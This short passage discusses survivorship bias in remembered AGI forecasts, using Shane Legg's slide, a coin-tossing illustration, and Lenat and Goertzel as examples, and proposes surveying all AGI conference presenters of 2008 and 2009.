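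Survivorship bias is harder to correct for. People still read Legg's slide because he went on to co-found DeepMind, and it would probably be forgotten if he had stayed in neuroscience. Suppose 64 researchers each made six yes-or-no forecasts by tossing a coin. On average, one would get all six right, and would seem to have unusual foresight to anyone who hadn't heard of the other 63. Legg had reasons for his forecasts, though he got some wrong. Other people at the time had reasons too, including Lenat, who spent decades on Cyc, and Goertzel, who was sure enough of OpenCog to worry that delay would cost lives.

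Which forecasters appear in any history of AGI therefore depends on how things turned out. A fairer test would look at what everyone who presented a design at the AGI conferences of 2008 and 2009 expected to happen next, including the majority whose systems nobody uses today.
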